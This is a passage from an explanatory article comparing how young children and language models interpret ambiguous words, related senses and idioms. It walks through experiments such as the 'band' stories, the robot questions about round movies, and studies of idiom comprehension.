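One main explanation is that young children can't yet use the meaning of a whole sentence to interpret its parts, perhaps because it takes too much mental effort. The other is that they can use any kind of cue but rely on those that have proved frequent and reliable, and word associations are always available. The difference between 39% and 21% counts against the strict form of the first explanation. If the second is right, children should do better when the cue to plausibility is one they have learned to trust.

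Verbs may be such a cue. Cabiddu tested 45 four-year-olds and 83 adults with stories like the one about Sophia, using the labelled sentences to help choose the verbs. "Twist" never appeared in those sentences with either kind of band, so a child who chooses the elastic band after "twisted" is probably using knowledge of what people can twist. By contrast, people can get either kind of band, but adults talking to children use "get" more with the elastic kind.

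Children picked the dominant sense in 62% of stories with verbs like "twisted" and 60% of stories with verbs like "got", compared with 26% when everything in the story pointed to the subordinate sense. Adults picked the dominant sense 88% of the time after verbs like "twisted", but the subordinate sense 65% of the time after verbs like "got". When the verb left both senses open, adults mostly went by the rest of the story, while children were more influenced by which sense usually follows the verb.

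The dominant sense was the right answer in all the stories with verbs like "twisted", so a confused child who fell back on the more familiar sense would also have scored well. Two of Cabiddu's further analyses make that explanation less likely. The degree of dominance had no detectable effect on choices in these stories, and the odds of a correct choice were about three times as high when parents reported that the child already used the verb. Both analyses were exploratory and based on only 12 words.

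The children also often chose wrongly when nothing was in conflict. In the "played in a band" stories, they chose the subordinate sense 56% of the time, while adults chose it 96% of the time. Almost a fifth of the children's choices were distractors, such as the sock.

### Getting an answer from a model

Cabiddu and colleagues used models from 14 families, including BERT, T5 and GPT. *Integrative approaches in child language processing* (Cabiddu, 2024) lists the families. The models had between 8 million and 1.63 billion parameters, and their training text ranged from 5 megabytes to 806 gigabytes.

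None of the models had to answer a question or choose a picture. Cabiddu and colleagues worked out each choice from the model's vectors, in three steps:

1. They ran 15,901 child-directed sentences through the model. Each contained one of 13 ambiguous words, with a label for its sense. For each sense, they averaged the vectors of the word to get a prototype, so that "band" had an elastic prototype and a musical one.
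2. They ran a test story through the model and took the vector for "band" in that story.
3. They compared this vector with both prototypes and counted the closer one as the model's choice.

These sentences were mostly the same as in ChiSense-12. Cabiddu and colleagues added four words and left out pairs such as "sun" and "son", which are ambiguous to a listener but not to a model that processes spelling.

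Closeness here means cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For example, imagine a model whose vectors have only two numbers. Its elastic prototype is (3, 1) and its musical prototype is (1, 3). In the story where Sophia listens to music and then twists a band, the vector for "band" comes out as (1, 2). The similarities are:

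- elastic: (3 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√10 × √5) = 5 / 7.07 = 0.71
- musical: (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) / (√10 × √5) = 7 / 7.07 = 0.99

The model's choice is therefore the music group, which is wrong. The mention of music has affected the vector more than "twisted" has.

After repeating this for every story, Cabiddu and colleagues had a percentage of dominant choices for each model and each type of story, as they did for the children. They then subtracted the percentage for stories that favour the subordinate sense from the percentage for stories that favour the dominant one. For the stories in which Dora stretches or listens to the band, the children's difference was 81 − 38 = 43 points. A model's final score was its own difference minus the children's. The models in this table are invented:

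| Learner | Dominant sense chosen, "stretched" stories | Dominant sense chosen, "listened to" stories | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 81% | 38% | 43 | 0 |
| Model A | 60% | 17% | 43 | 0 |
| Model B | 95% | 5% | 90 | +47 |
| Model C | 70% | 68% | 2 | −41 |

Model A responds to the change of verb exactly as much as the children do. Model B gets nearly everything right, which makes it less like a child. The story barely affects Model C's choices, and it chooses the dominant sense about as often as that sense occurs in the sentences.

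### How the models compared

When all the cues agreed, larger models and models trained on more text used context better. Some models showed a smaller difference than the children did, and others showed a larger one.

The models also did about 10 points better when the cue was in the same sentence as "band" than when it was in the sentence before. The cue's position made little difference to the children, whose choices shifted by 43 points when it was in the same sentence and 46 when it was in the sentence before. Cabiddu and colleagues speculate that children can draw on experience of the world. A child knows that a drawer holds objects, even if "drawer" and "band" rarely occur together. A model that learns from text alone may depend more on words that often appear close to each other.

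Most models did worse than the children when association and plausibility conflicted. These models' choices hardly changed when "anyone" became "anything", and neither a larger model nor more training text reliably helped. The children's difference was only 18 points, so the test was hard for them too.

The models did better with verbs like "twisted". Larger models were more sensitive to these verbs, but more training text again made no detectable difference. The models responded less to verbs like "got". This is weak evidence about understanding, because the link between "get" and elastic bands comes from how adults talk to small children, and models trained on sources such as Wikipedia have had little chance to learn it.

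### What the scoring hides

Cabiddu and colleagues scored the difference between two percentages to remove the effect of the models' bias towards the dominant sense. In the labelled sentences, the dominant sense made up 69% of uses on average. Only models trained on little text chose it about that often, and models trained on more text chose it less. Without the subtraction, a model trained on very little text might have looked childlike just because it favoured common senses.

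The bias is also less childlike than it may seem. Averaged across the four percentages for stories in which the cues agreed, the children chose the dominant sense 58% of the time. A model that chooses it 69% of the time is closer to the children's input than to their answers. Some of the bias could come from the scoring. The elastic prototype is less noisy because it averages 178 sentences and the other averages 58. Vectors that carry hardly any information about the sense could therefore be closer to the elastic prototype.

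With this subtraction, learners who answer very differently can get the same score. Suppose a model chooses the elastic band in 36% of the "twisted" stories and in none of the "played in" stories. Its difference is 36 points, the same as the children's (62 − 26), so its score is a perfect 0. Yet the model usually chooses the music group after "twisted", when the children usually choose the elastic band.

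In the raw choices for the contrastive stories, Cabiddu and colleagues found that the models preferred the subordinate sense more than the children did, probably because words such as "music" in the opening sentence affected the models more. So the models relied on association at the expense of plausibility, an error typical of children, more than the children did.

In a follow-up analysis, Cabiddu and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which compares the percentages themselves, and controlled for the dominant-sense bias. Models with less training text were then closer to the children in the "twisted" stories. The closest had trained on about 100 million tokens, an amount that earlier research had judged realistic for ten-year-olds. But a small amount of text isn't enough to make a model childlike, since BabyBERTa, which trained on only 5 million tokens of speech to children, showed no sensitivity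 to sentence context.

Other features of the method may have put the models at a disadvantage. Cabiddu and colleagues took the vectors from each model's last four layers. But Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, cites work showing that DeBERTa-v3, one of the model families compared, separates senses best in its middle layers. The prototypes also came from speech to children, which differs from most of the models' training text. The children were also at a disadvantage, because only they could choose a sock.

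This comparison reaches the fourth level of match, the response to changed cues, but only on average. A model and a group of children could therefore have the same score even if one did badly on "band" and the other on "bat". Cabiddu and colleagues left comparing individual words for later work.

### Where larger models stand

These results cover only models with at most about 1.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, used a different test on larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They gave each model a sentence and a list of dictionary definitions for one word in it, and asked which definition fit.

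On the main test, GPT-4o scored 82.3 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.9. Always choosing the most frequent sense would have scored 65.2. The best specialised system scored 83.0, but only 7.4 on a set of 476 especially hard items. GPT-4o scored 45.6 on those items, so it was still far from mastering unusual uses.

Meconi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with an expert on 400 items. The expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o 82.5%. They judged 45 of GPT-4o's 70 errors to be borderline, mostly because the dictionary's distinctions are so fine, and the other 25 to be serious. In one serious error, a man "started to cross the street", and GPT-4o chose the definition of "start" as jumping in surprise. Only 2 of the expert's 35 errors were serious. The expert also got only a third of GPT-4o's 45 borderline items wrong.

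The order of the definitions also affected scores. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled them, the smallest model's score fell from 56.3 to 40.4, while GPT-4o's fell by one point. The smallest model had one billion parameters. The dictionary they used, WordNet, generally lists common senses first, so a small model that tends to pick the first option can appear to prefer dominant senses.

The results were better when the models could use their own words. For 550 items, an expert judged definitions, explanations and new example sentences by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. On the items from the main test, GPT-4o did as follows:

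| Task | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Write a dictionary definition | 90% |
| Explain the word in the sentence | 96% |
| Write three new sentences with the same sense | 93% |

Llama 3.3 reached 98% for explanations of words in news sentences, the highest figure in the study. Explanation is also the easiest task, because an explanation only has to fit the given sentence, while writing new sentences requires using the same sense in another context. GPT-4o usually managed this, but in about a third of all cases at least one sentence closely copied the pattern of the original. In one of its mistakes, it was given a sentence about "ringers" who ring church bells and wrote one in which the ringers were chess grandmasters.

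Philippov and colleagues found that more recent models do better on the dictionary task. But rare senses remain a weakness. Navigli reports that models often misclassify them and that translation systems systematically mistranslate them.

Navigli also describes a 2024 experiment that replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one but kept the same list of senses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 70% to 56%, and smaller models fell below 40%. So the models had been relying partly on what they knew about the word, including which sense is common. People would probably lose some accuracy too, because many sentences fit more than one of the listed senses.

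High scores on these tests don't show how a large model would handle Sophia and the twisted band. In most ordinary sentences, as in the first stories about Dora, all the cues favor the same sense. A model can get these sentences right through association, plausibility or a mixture of the two, and only contrastive items can show which it used.

### The parts of a model that pick up the cue

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it uses a cue. A model moves information between words through units called attention heads. For each word, a head assigns weights to that word and the ones before it, which add up to 1, and combines information from them in those proportions. If a head gives "marinated" a weight of 0.8 when it processes "lamb" in "marinated lamb", most of what it adds to the vector for "lamb" comes from "marinated".

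In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that help with ambiguous words in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the two meanings were, from 1 to 5. For each pair, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word, then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings these distances explained.

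In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the distances explained 15% of the variation. They explained 52% in the model with 410 million parameters and 60%, the best result, in the one with 6.9 billion. Agreement between people corresponds to 64%. During training, the improvement came early and fairly suddenly. The smallest model was close to its final level after 4.2 billion tokens, about 1.4% of its training, while the larger ones kept improving.

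Over the same period, some attention heads began to give more weight to the word that settles the meaning. In the smallest model, two heads in the third layer stood out, and by the end of training one of them gave that word an average weight of 0.76. But in these sentences that word always comes directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that attends to the previous word, whatever it is, would behave the same way.

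Rivière and Trott checked this by changing the sentences. In "friendly sort of lamb", the head with a weight of 0.76 switched mainly to "of", because it had mostly been attending to the previous word. The other head still attended to "friendly". When they replaced the adjective with a verb, as in "He swung the bat", neither head attended much to the verb, but a different set of heads did. The model with 410 million parameters had several heads that attended to the decisive word in all of these variations.

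To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott disabled them by zeroing the numbers that direct their attention, then compared the effect with that of disabling other heads in the same layers. In the smallest model, disabling the two heads lowered the score by about 21 percentage points more, as a share of the original score, than disabling the comparison heads. In the larger model, disabling the most promising heads caused an extra loss of less than one percentage point, and there was no detectable loss in its best layer. The larger model has 384 heads, so others probably do the same work.

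Two models that learned from the same text solve the same problem in different ways. The smaller one depends on a few heads tied to particular positions and kinds of word, while the larger one has more general heads and does not depend heavily on any of them. It is also unclear whether these heads serve only to resolve ambiguity, since Rivière and Trott point out that they may do the same for "marinated pork", which is not ambiguous.

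Each of these sentences contains only one cue. Running the experiment on the children's stories, where "music" and "twisted" conflict, would show which heads respond to each word. Researchers could then disable the heads that respond to "music" and see whether the model's choice changes from the music group to the elastic band.

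## Words with related meanings, such as DVD and movie

"Band" is a homonym, so a child has to learn its two unrelated senses separately. The senses of "DVD" are related. In "a round DVD", the word means a disc, and in "an hour-long DVD", it means the film on the disc. Polysemous words, whose senses are related in this way, are far more common than homonyms. Srinivasan, Berner and Rabagliati cite a count of one English dictionary in *Children’s use of polysemy to structure new word meanings*, which found that 84% of the words were polysemous and 7.4% were homonyms.

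Many polysemous words follow regular patterns. These are six of the nine that Srinivasan and colleagues list:

| Pattern | One sense | Related sense |
|---|---|---|
| Object and content | The book won't fit in my bag. | The book is thought-provoking. |
| Animal and meat | The chicken seemed thirsty. | The chicken was delicious. |
| Material and thing made of it | The window is made of glass. | She drank from the glass. |
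| Container and contents | She scrubbed the pot. | She stirred the pot. |
| Tool and action | She has a new shovel. | She will shovel the snow. |
| Artist and work | Picasso was born in Spain. | The museum bought a Picasso. |

People also apply these patterns to words they have never heard used that way. Rabagliati, Marcus and Pylkkänen (2010), in *Shifting senses in lexical semantic development*, give the example of a steaming saucer of Sasquatch, the legendary ape of the Pacific Northwest. Readers understand at once that "Sasquatch" here means the animal's meat, so they can't be relying on a memorised list of senses.

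The patterns that let a word take on a related meaning have limits. People can say they stirred the pot when they mean the soup in it, but they can't say they cracked the soup when they mean the pot. Similarly, they can say a DVD is an hour long but not that a movie is round. Some limits may vary between languages. English speakers can say they read Dickens, but Rabagliati and colleagues cite an argument that Mandarin speakers can't use an author's name for the author's books. Adults rarely tell children that movies aren't round, so children have to work out most of the limits from what they hear.

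Rabagliati and colleagues call a sense licensed if adult speakers allow it and unlicensed if they don't. A conservative learner would accept only the senses it had already heard, so it would at first reject some licensed ones. A productive learner would guess at new senses freely, so it would at first accept some unlicensed ones and later learn to rule them out.

### Could a movie be round?

To find out which kind of learner children are, Rabagliati and colleagues tested 53 children between three and a half and eight and a half years old, along with 18 college-age adults. The experimenter told each child that a robot wanted to learn about the world and would sometimes ask very silly questions. A helper operated the robot, which had two computer screens for eyes. It showed a picture on them and asked questions like these:

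| Question | Sense needed for a yes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Could a DVD be round? | disc | ordinary |
| Could a movie be an hour long? | film | ordinary |
| Could a DVD be an hour long? | film | licensed |
| Could a movie be round? | disc | unlicensed |

Other questions were about containers and their contents, or about objects and events. For instance, "Could a boy start a picture?" makes sense if starting a picture means starting to draw one. Each of the three patterns had five sets of four questions.

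In the stories about "band", four-year-olds often went by which words tend to occur together. Rabagliati and colleagues made sure this habit could not explain why children accepted unlicensed senses. They measured how strongly the words in each question are associated in text. For questions about things like DVDs and movies, the average association was 0.21 for the unlicensed questions and 0.07 for the licensed ones. A child who relied on association alone would therefore have found a round movie more acceptable than an hour-long DVD. The robot also asked questions such as "Could a rock be angry?" to catch children who say yes to everything.

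Children answered as productive learners would. At every age, they accepted the licensed questions about as often as adults did. Younger children also accepted many of the unlicensed questions about events and movies, far more often than questions about angry rocks. Acceptance of these unlicensed questions fell with age and reached the adult level at around seven.

Containers were an exception, because even the youngest children rarely accepted that soup could be cracked. But adults accepted the change of sense that English allows, as in stirring a pot, only about half the time. Rabagliati and colleagues suggest that grammar may have discouraged both changes of sense, because "a pot" suggests a solid object and "some soup" a substance. Alternatively, children may learn these limits early because they can see and touch both pots and soup.

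### What the children meant by "yes"

In a second experiment, 20 children between 3 years 8 months and 6 years 2 months old answered a shorter list of questions. They said yes at these rates:

| Pattern | Licensed example | Yes | Unlicensed example | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and content | Could a DVD be an hour long? | 70% | Could a movie be round? | 57% |
| Object and event | Could a boy start a picture? | 93% | Could drawing a picture be large? | 58% |
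| Container and contents | Could a pot be stirred? | 58% | Could some soup be cracked? | 10% |

With so few children, the difference between 70% and 57% could be due to chance. The questions about events also have a weakness that the questions about movies don't. "Drawing a picture" contains the word "picture", so a child who missed the word "drawing" would rightly agree that a picture can be large.

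Children might also say yes because they are confused about what a movie is. Frank Keil, whose "grandpa" experiments were described earlier, argued that young children don't fully separate objects from events. If so, they might think a movie itself can be round. The experimenter therefore asked children to explain some of their answers. One child said that a movie could be round "If the DVD was round".

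After ordinary questions, which didn't require the word's other sense, children referred to that sense in about 6% of the explanations that contained relevant information. They did so in 62% after licensed questions and 69% after unlicensed ones. So a child who accepted a round movie was usually thinking of the disc.

Next, the experimenter told the child that Winnie the Pooh, a stuffed toy, hadn't been paying attention and wanted to know what the robot had asked. When children repeated ordinary and licensed questions, they usually kept the original word, replacing it with a word for the other sense in 21% and 25% of relevant answers, respectively. For unlicensed questions, they replaced it in 76% of relevant answers. For example, "Could a song be shiny?" might become "Could a CD be shiny?"

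This is strong evidence that missing vocabulary doesn't explain the errors. A toddler may call a squirrel a dog because he doesn't have the word "squirrel", but a child who changes "song" to "CD" knows the word "CD" and can retrieve it. Toddlers also stretch words further when they speak than when they listen, while these older children did the opposite, accepting senses that they avoided in their own speech. Rabagliati and colleagues point out that guessing freely helps a listener follow what others mean, whereas a speaker who uses an unfamiliar sense only risks being misunderstood. They add that younger children with fewer words might be less careful.

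### How wrong were they?

The children may have been making allowances for the robot more than making mistakes. They knew that the robot was ignorant, and the picture for the DVD questions showed both a disc and a case with a scene from a film. Someone who sees a disc and hears a clumsy question about a round movie can guess what the speaker means. The children who changed "song" to "CD" may even have been correcting the robot. If the children were making allowances, older children might understand the question the same way but be stricter about its wording.

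Rabagliati and colleagues think that growing strictness probably plays some part, but doubt that it is the main change. Adults were split on questions about stirring a pot, and young children did not accept these questions more often than adults, as they should have if they were simply more lenient. This argument is reasonable, but it is less convincing for movies and discs because it comes from the one pattern in which children behaved like adults throughout.

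Adults also accept some sentences that mix related meanings, such as one saying that an unsuccessful movie took up a lot of shelf space, although only the discs or tapes do that. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), two language models wrote situations in which odd sentences might make sense. One model's situations made the sentences more sensible 72.7% of the time, and the other's did so 76.4% of the time. So a round movie is not complete nonsense to an adult, and young children may just need less context to accept it.

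The shelf-space example fits the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg's theory that a word can shift from one thing to another if the first makes the second predictable. A pot usually has something in it, so "pot" can stand for the contents, but soup can be in almost any container, so "soup" doesn't work well for referring to a particular one. If he is right, children would learn the limits on these shifts as they learn how things go together. Another theory is that children begin with rules that work in both directions and gradually drop the ones they never hear anyone use. The experiments are compatible with both theories.

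### When children are too cautious

In other tests, children hold on to the meaning they already know. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Mazzocco in which stories used a familiar word for something unrelated, as in "Becky pushed the sharp metal rope into the dirt". Even seven- and eight-year-olds often chose a picture of a rope instead of a spade. When "gler" replaced "rope", they readily chose the spade. The sentence therefore gave them enough information to choose correctly, but knowing the familiar meaning of "rope" often stopped them from using it.

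Children have less trouble with related senses. Srinivasan and colleagues mention research in which four- and five-year-olds learned "tima" as a name for a chicken and readily took it to mean the meat too. In their own experiments, children heard "some gup" for a material and "a gup" for an object made of it. Children usually extend a new object name to things of the same shape, but these children were more likely to extend it to things of the same material. The effect disappeared when the two meanings had no visible connection.

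Children learn related meanings more easily than unrelated ones even when the relation follows no regular pattern. A bottle cap and a baseball cap have something in common, but nobody could predict from this that English uses one word for both. Floyd and Goldberg (2020), in *Children Make Use of Relationships Across Meanings in Word Learning*, taught children aged four and a half to seven four new words, each with several meanings. The children learned the words better when the meanings were related, and still did well on those words a week later.

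But children may find such connections easier to remember than to discover. Floyd and Goldberg showed one object at a time, so it was clear what each word referred to. In 2025, *The development of polyseme learning under uncertainty*, by LaTourrette, Gomes and colleagues, used the same pictures but showed two objects together and said only that one of them was, for example, a "dax". The next time the word came up, learners saw two different objects, each related to one of the earlier pair. Learners who expect a word's meanings to be related should choose the object related to their previous choice.

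| Test | Adults | Children aged 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects alike in shape or material | 73% | 56% |
| Pairs that share a word in another language | 67% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50%. The children's small preference in the first test came entirely from objects with the same shape. In the second test, which used pairs such as a saw and a mountain range (both "sierra" in Spanish), the children were practically guessing. LaTourrette and colleagues suggest that a connection between two meanings may help children remember them without helping them find the second one.

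Older children have similar trouble at school. Deignan, Candarli and Semino (2026), in *Children’s ability to interpret metaphorical polysemy in educational materials*, interviewed 30 children in northern England three times as they moved from primary to secondary school, at ages 10 to 12. Of the 54 words the children found difficult, seven had another meaning they already knew, including "mean", "product" and "volume". One boy found "volume" confusing in mathematics because it was "like on a TV or something". When a text used a known word in a new metaphorical sense, the children tended to rely on the old sense even where it didn't fit. They often struggled to work out the new one even with help. The study used group discussions, so it doesn't give an error rate.

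Knowing that a word is metaphorical isn't always enough to understand it. Deignan and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which some children and teenagers thought that the greenhouse effect involved a thin, glass-like shell around the Earth. They had carried over the structure of a greenhouse instead of the way it traps heat.

The two kinds of error are compatible, because children seem to extend words freely when they know how two things are connected and cautiously when they would have to discover the connection. Children who accept a round movie know about both films and discs, and know that one comes on the other, so they only have to use a familiar connection in the wrong direction. A child who meets "volume" in a mathematics lesson may have no concept yet of the space inside a solid, and so has no second meaning to give the word. With "rope" and a spade, the child knows both things,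 but there is no connection between them.

The type of test probably matters as well. It is easy to say yes to a robot, and the question prompts the child to look for a sense that fits. In the story about the spade, the pictures included a rope as an alternative. Some of the difference between liberal and cautious children could therefore come from comparing answers to yes-or-no questions with picture choices.

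### How close related senses are in a model

In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) tested whether models place related senses closer together than unrelated ones. They used 28 polysemous nouns, some of which also had an unrelated sense. People rated how similar a word's meaning was in pairs of sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". Others rated sentences that combined the two uses. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of the models' vectors for the same words.

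| Measure | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: similarity of meaning | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| People: acceptability of combining both uses | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| BERT Large | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| BERT Base | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ELMo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Human and model similarity scores are on different scales, so their order is more informative than their size. In all three models, related senses fall between identical and unrelated ones in similarity, as they do for people, and this pattern is clearest in BERT Large. But people find some pairs of related senses much closer than others, and BERT Large did not consistently reproduce those differences. When Haber and Poesio sorted its vectors into groups, the groups separated homonyms and some kinds of related senses well, but consistently failed to separate other kinds.

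A more tightly controlled test, *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), gave a less humanlike result. It used pairs of sentences that differed in little more than one word, such as "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". 77 students rated how related the shared word's meanings were on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 4 for the same sense, 2 for related senses and 0 for unrelated ones. BERT and ELMo placed different senses further apart than identical ones, but showed no reliable difference between related and unrelated senses. Both models are now old and small, and the best of the Pythia models in the previous section matched people's ratings almost as closely as people agree with one another.

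Two senses can also be close in a model simply because they share a spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in every layer of GPT-2, BERT and a Pythia model, the neurons that respond to one word in two senses overlap more than the neurons that respond to two synonyms. So to show that a model relates the two senses of "chicken", a study has to find that they are closer together than the senses of a homonym, which also share a spelling.

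### Testing models with invented words

Distances between vectors do not show which senses a model would accept. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, come closer to the robot's questions. They made up words and used four sentences to establish what each one meant. Someone rinses a "glempkit", puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim, so it must be a container. Someone else blends a "tropmir" with milk and spreads it on dough, so it must be a substance. The model then has to prefer one of two endings:

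- Then he sipped the glempkit.
- Then he chipped the tropmir.

The first ending uses a container's name for its contents, which English allows. The second uses the name of the contents for the container. Two native speakers preferred the first kind of ending in 94% of cases on average. The rate was 85% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 75% for GPT-5.4, and close to 50% for several smaller models. GPT-5.4 had to choose an ending, whereas the result for Qwen3-32B comes from the probabilities it assigned, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap between them.

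Since the words were new, the models could not have memorised these uses. The larger ones must have applied a pattern learned from other words, as readers do with the saucer of Sasquatch. But a model that prefers the licensed sense may still accept the unlicensed one. The children in the second robot experiment accepted licensed senses more often overall, but still said yes to most of the unlicensed questions about movies. The test also used containers and contents, the pattern in which even young children behaved like adults. Questions about round movies and shiny songs would make it easier to detect whether a model accepts too many senses, as children do.

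Bonial and colleagues did find that models were too permissive about grammar. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", even though "the sleeping cat" is fine. In an earlier experiment, people put adjectives like "asleep" before the noun 20% of the time, compared with 78% for other adjectives. They partly extended this restriction to invented adjectives, putting words like "asneld" before the noun 62% of the time, compared with 88% for other invented adjectives. GPT-5.4 applied the restriction to real adjectives (22.5% against 95%) but not to invented ones, where it put words like "asneld" before the noun slightly more often than the others (75% against 65%).

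The models could nearly always tell which invented words belonged with "asleep" when asked directly, but they didn't apply the restriction. Bonial and colleagues explain that text doesn't record what people avoid saying. Children face the same difficulty with movies, which no one describes as round, and they overcome it by about age seven. If models treat word senses as they treat these adjectives, they should reject a round movie but may accept a similar description of a newly invented kind of film. That would differ from the children's error, which occurs with words they know.

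### Drawing both senses at once

People find it odd to use two unrelated senses of a word at the same time, and participants in Haber and Poesio's experiment gave such uses a low rating of 0.41. Some related senses also clash. For example, few people would say that someone took a door off its hinges and walked through it.

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 sometimes drew both senses of a homonym in one picture, though a person would keep them apart. For example, a request for a bat at a baseball stadium could produce both the animal and a baseball bat. DALL-E 2 is several years old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to current image generators.

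This error is different from choosing the dominant sense, because the generator hasn't selected a single sense. The experiments with "band" and "rope" couldn't have revealed it in children, because they had to choose a single picture. The test of the 45 language models couldn't have revealed it either, because it always counted one sense or the other. For a fair comparison with an image generator, a researcher could ask children to draw the scene and see whether any of them draw both bats.

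## Children who take idioms literally

A child who agrees that a DVD can be an hour long is using a familiar connection between discs and films. Many idioms lack such a connection. Nothing about buckets suggests death, so a child who hears "kick the bucket" for the first time can only work out the meaning from the situation. Children often take the words literally instead. Psychologists disagree about whether young children go through a stage in which they can't interpret a phrase any other way.

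### What makes an idiom hard

Familiarity is how often the child has heard the idiom. It builds up slowly because any one idiom is fairly rare. *Old Dogs and New Tricks* notes that exactly how children learn idioms is still unclear. Transparency is how strongly the words hint at the meaning. "To skate on thin ice" suggests danger, while the meaning of "to take the biscuit" is less clear from its words. A story or situation that supports the meaning can also help the child understand the idiom.

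Vulchanova, Vulchanov and Stankova, in *Idiom comprehension in the first language*, compared three groups of 20 Bulgarian speakers, who explained 56 common idioms aloud. These are their average scores:

| Kind of idiom | Ages 6–7 | Ages 9–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the body, like "feel it in one's bones" | 35% | 78% | 91% |
| Rooted in local culture, like "a red herring" | 11% | 48% | 88% |
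| Proverbs | 14% | 56% | 86% |
| All | 22% | 63% | 88% |

Vulchanova and colleagues consider the idioms about the body more transparent than the cultural ones, which would help explain why children learn the body idioms earlier.

Transparency may help children most when an idiom comes with a story. In *Linguistic factors in children's understanding of idioms*, Gibbs (1987) tested children from kindergarten to fourth grade. After a short story, children at every grade level explained transparent idioms such as "hold your tongue" better than opaque ones such as "beat around the bush". Without a story, there was little difference. With a story, the younger children also did better on idioms with a fixed form, like "turn back the clock", than on those whose form can vary, like "lay down the law".

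In *Involvement of Executive Functions in Idiom Comprehension*, Lacroix, Troles and colleagues (2024) had 109 French speakers choose endings for 24 illustrated stories. Guessing would give 8 idiomatic endings. Six-year-olds averaged 6.1, eight-year-olds 9.0, eleven-year-olds 13.4, adolescents 20.4 and adults 22.8. Familiarity and a supportive story helped, but transparency made no detectable difference. This may be because the transparency ratings came from adults who already knew what each idiom meant, which makes the hints in its wording easier to see.

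### How children learn to look beyond the words

Levorato and Cacciari (1992), in *Children's comprehension and production of idioms*, tested whether children get better at idioms mainly by hearing them often or by learning to work out the meaning from context. In three experiments with 264 children, aged 6 years 9 months to 11 years 9 months, familiarity with an idiom played a minor role, and only for children who couldn't yet use context.

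Levorato and Cacciari developed the second explanation into what they call the global elaboration model. Oakhill, Cain and Nesi, in *Understanding of idiomatic expressions in context in skilled and less-skilled comprehenders*, give an example that shows how it works. Steve and John have lost their jobs, and become friends because they are "in the same boat". To understand this, a child has to:

1. keep track of the story as a whole;
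2. notice that a real boat doesn't fit it;
3. work out a meaning that does fit, such as being in the same difficulty.

According to the model, young children tend to interpret a text bit by bit, so they often fail to notice that the boat is out of place. Others notice but can't find a better meaning. None of these steps is specific to idioms, so children who follow stories well should also be good at understanding idioms.

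Levorato and Nesi, in *Reading comprehension and understanding idioms*, found some support for this prediction. They tested children with poor comprehension and retested them eight months later. Those whose general comprehension had improved also did better on idioms. But something else, such as a growing vocabulary, could have improved both.

### Left out in the cold

Older children have had more time to learn idioms, so a higher score doesn't prove that they are better at working out new ones. In *The development of idiom comprehension*, Cain, Towse and Knight (2008) dealt with this problem by translating idioms from other European languages that have no equivalent in British English. They used six transparent ones, such as "to drown in a glass of water", and six opaque ones, such as "to have salt in your pumpkin", along with six English idioms of each kind.

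In their first experiment, 20 children aged 7 to 8, 20 children aged 9 to 10 and 19 adults chose a meaning for each idiom on its own. At least two weeks later, they did so again after a short story. In one story, Karen gets the lead in the school play. Her jealous friends leave no space for her at their lunch table, and she feels "left out in the cold". The possible answers were:

- to be ignored (idiomatic, and correct);
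- to sit by an open window (literal);
- to make friends jealous (plausible in the story, but wrong);
- to keep friends waiting (not plausible in the story).

This table gives the average number of correct answers out of 6. Guessing would give 1.5.

| Idioms | Ages 7–8: alone / story | Ages 9–10: alone / story | Adults: alone / story |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, transparent | 1.15 / 2.50 | 3.10 / 3.30 | 5.68 / 5.63 |
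| English, opaque | 0.85 / 1.65 | 1.30 / 2.90 | 4.74 / 5.95 |
| Translated, transparent | 1.70 / 2.40 | 3.05 / 3.50 | 5.68 / 5.68 |
| Translated, opaque | 1.10 / 2.30 | 1.50 / 2.95 | 1.95 / 5.26 |

Adults did not do reliably better than guessing on the translated opaque idioms without a story, but with one they got nearly all of them right. The older children got about half of the translated transparent idioms right without a story, so they could use hints in the words. The younger children did no better than guessing on any kind of idiom without a story, and on opaque English idioms they did reliably worse. The English idioms were evidently not very familiar to them, because they did no better on these than on the translated ones.

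Literal answers made up between 41% and 55% of the younger children's errors without a story, depending on the kind of idiom, and between 12% and 31% with one. These are percentages of errors, so they overstate how often the children answered literally. As shares of all answers, with the four kinds of idiom combined, the figures are:

| Answer | Ages 7–8, alone | Ages 7–8, story | Ages 9–10, alone | Ages 9–10, story |
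|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic | 20% | 37% | 37% | 53% |
| Literal | 39% | 13% | 18% | 6% |
| Wrong but plausible in the story | 19% | 33% | 26% | 25% |
| Not plausible in the story | 22% | 17% | 19% | 17% |

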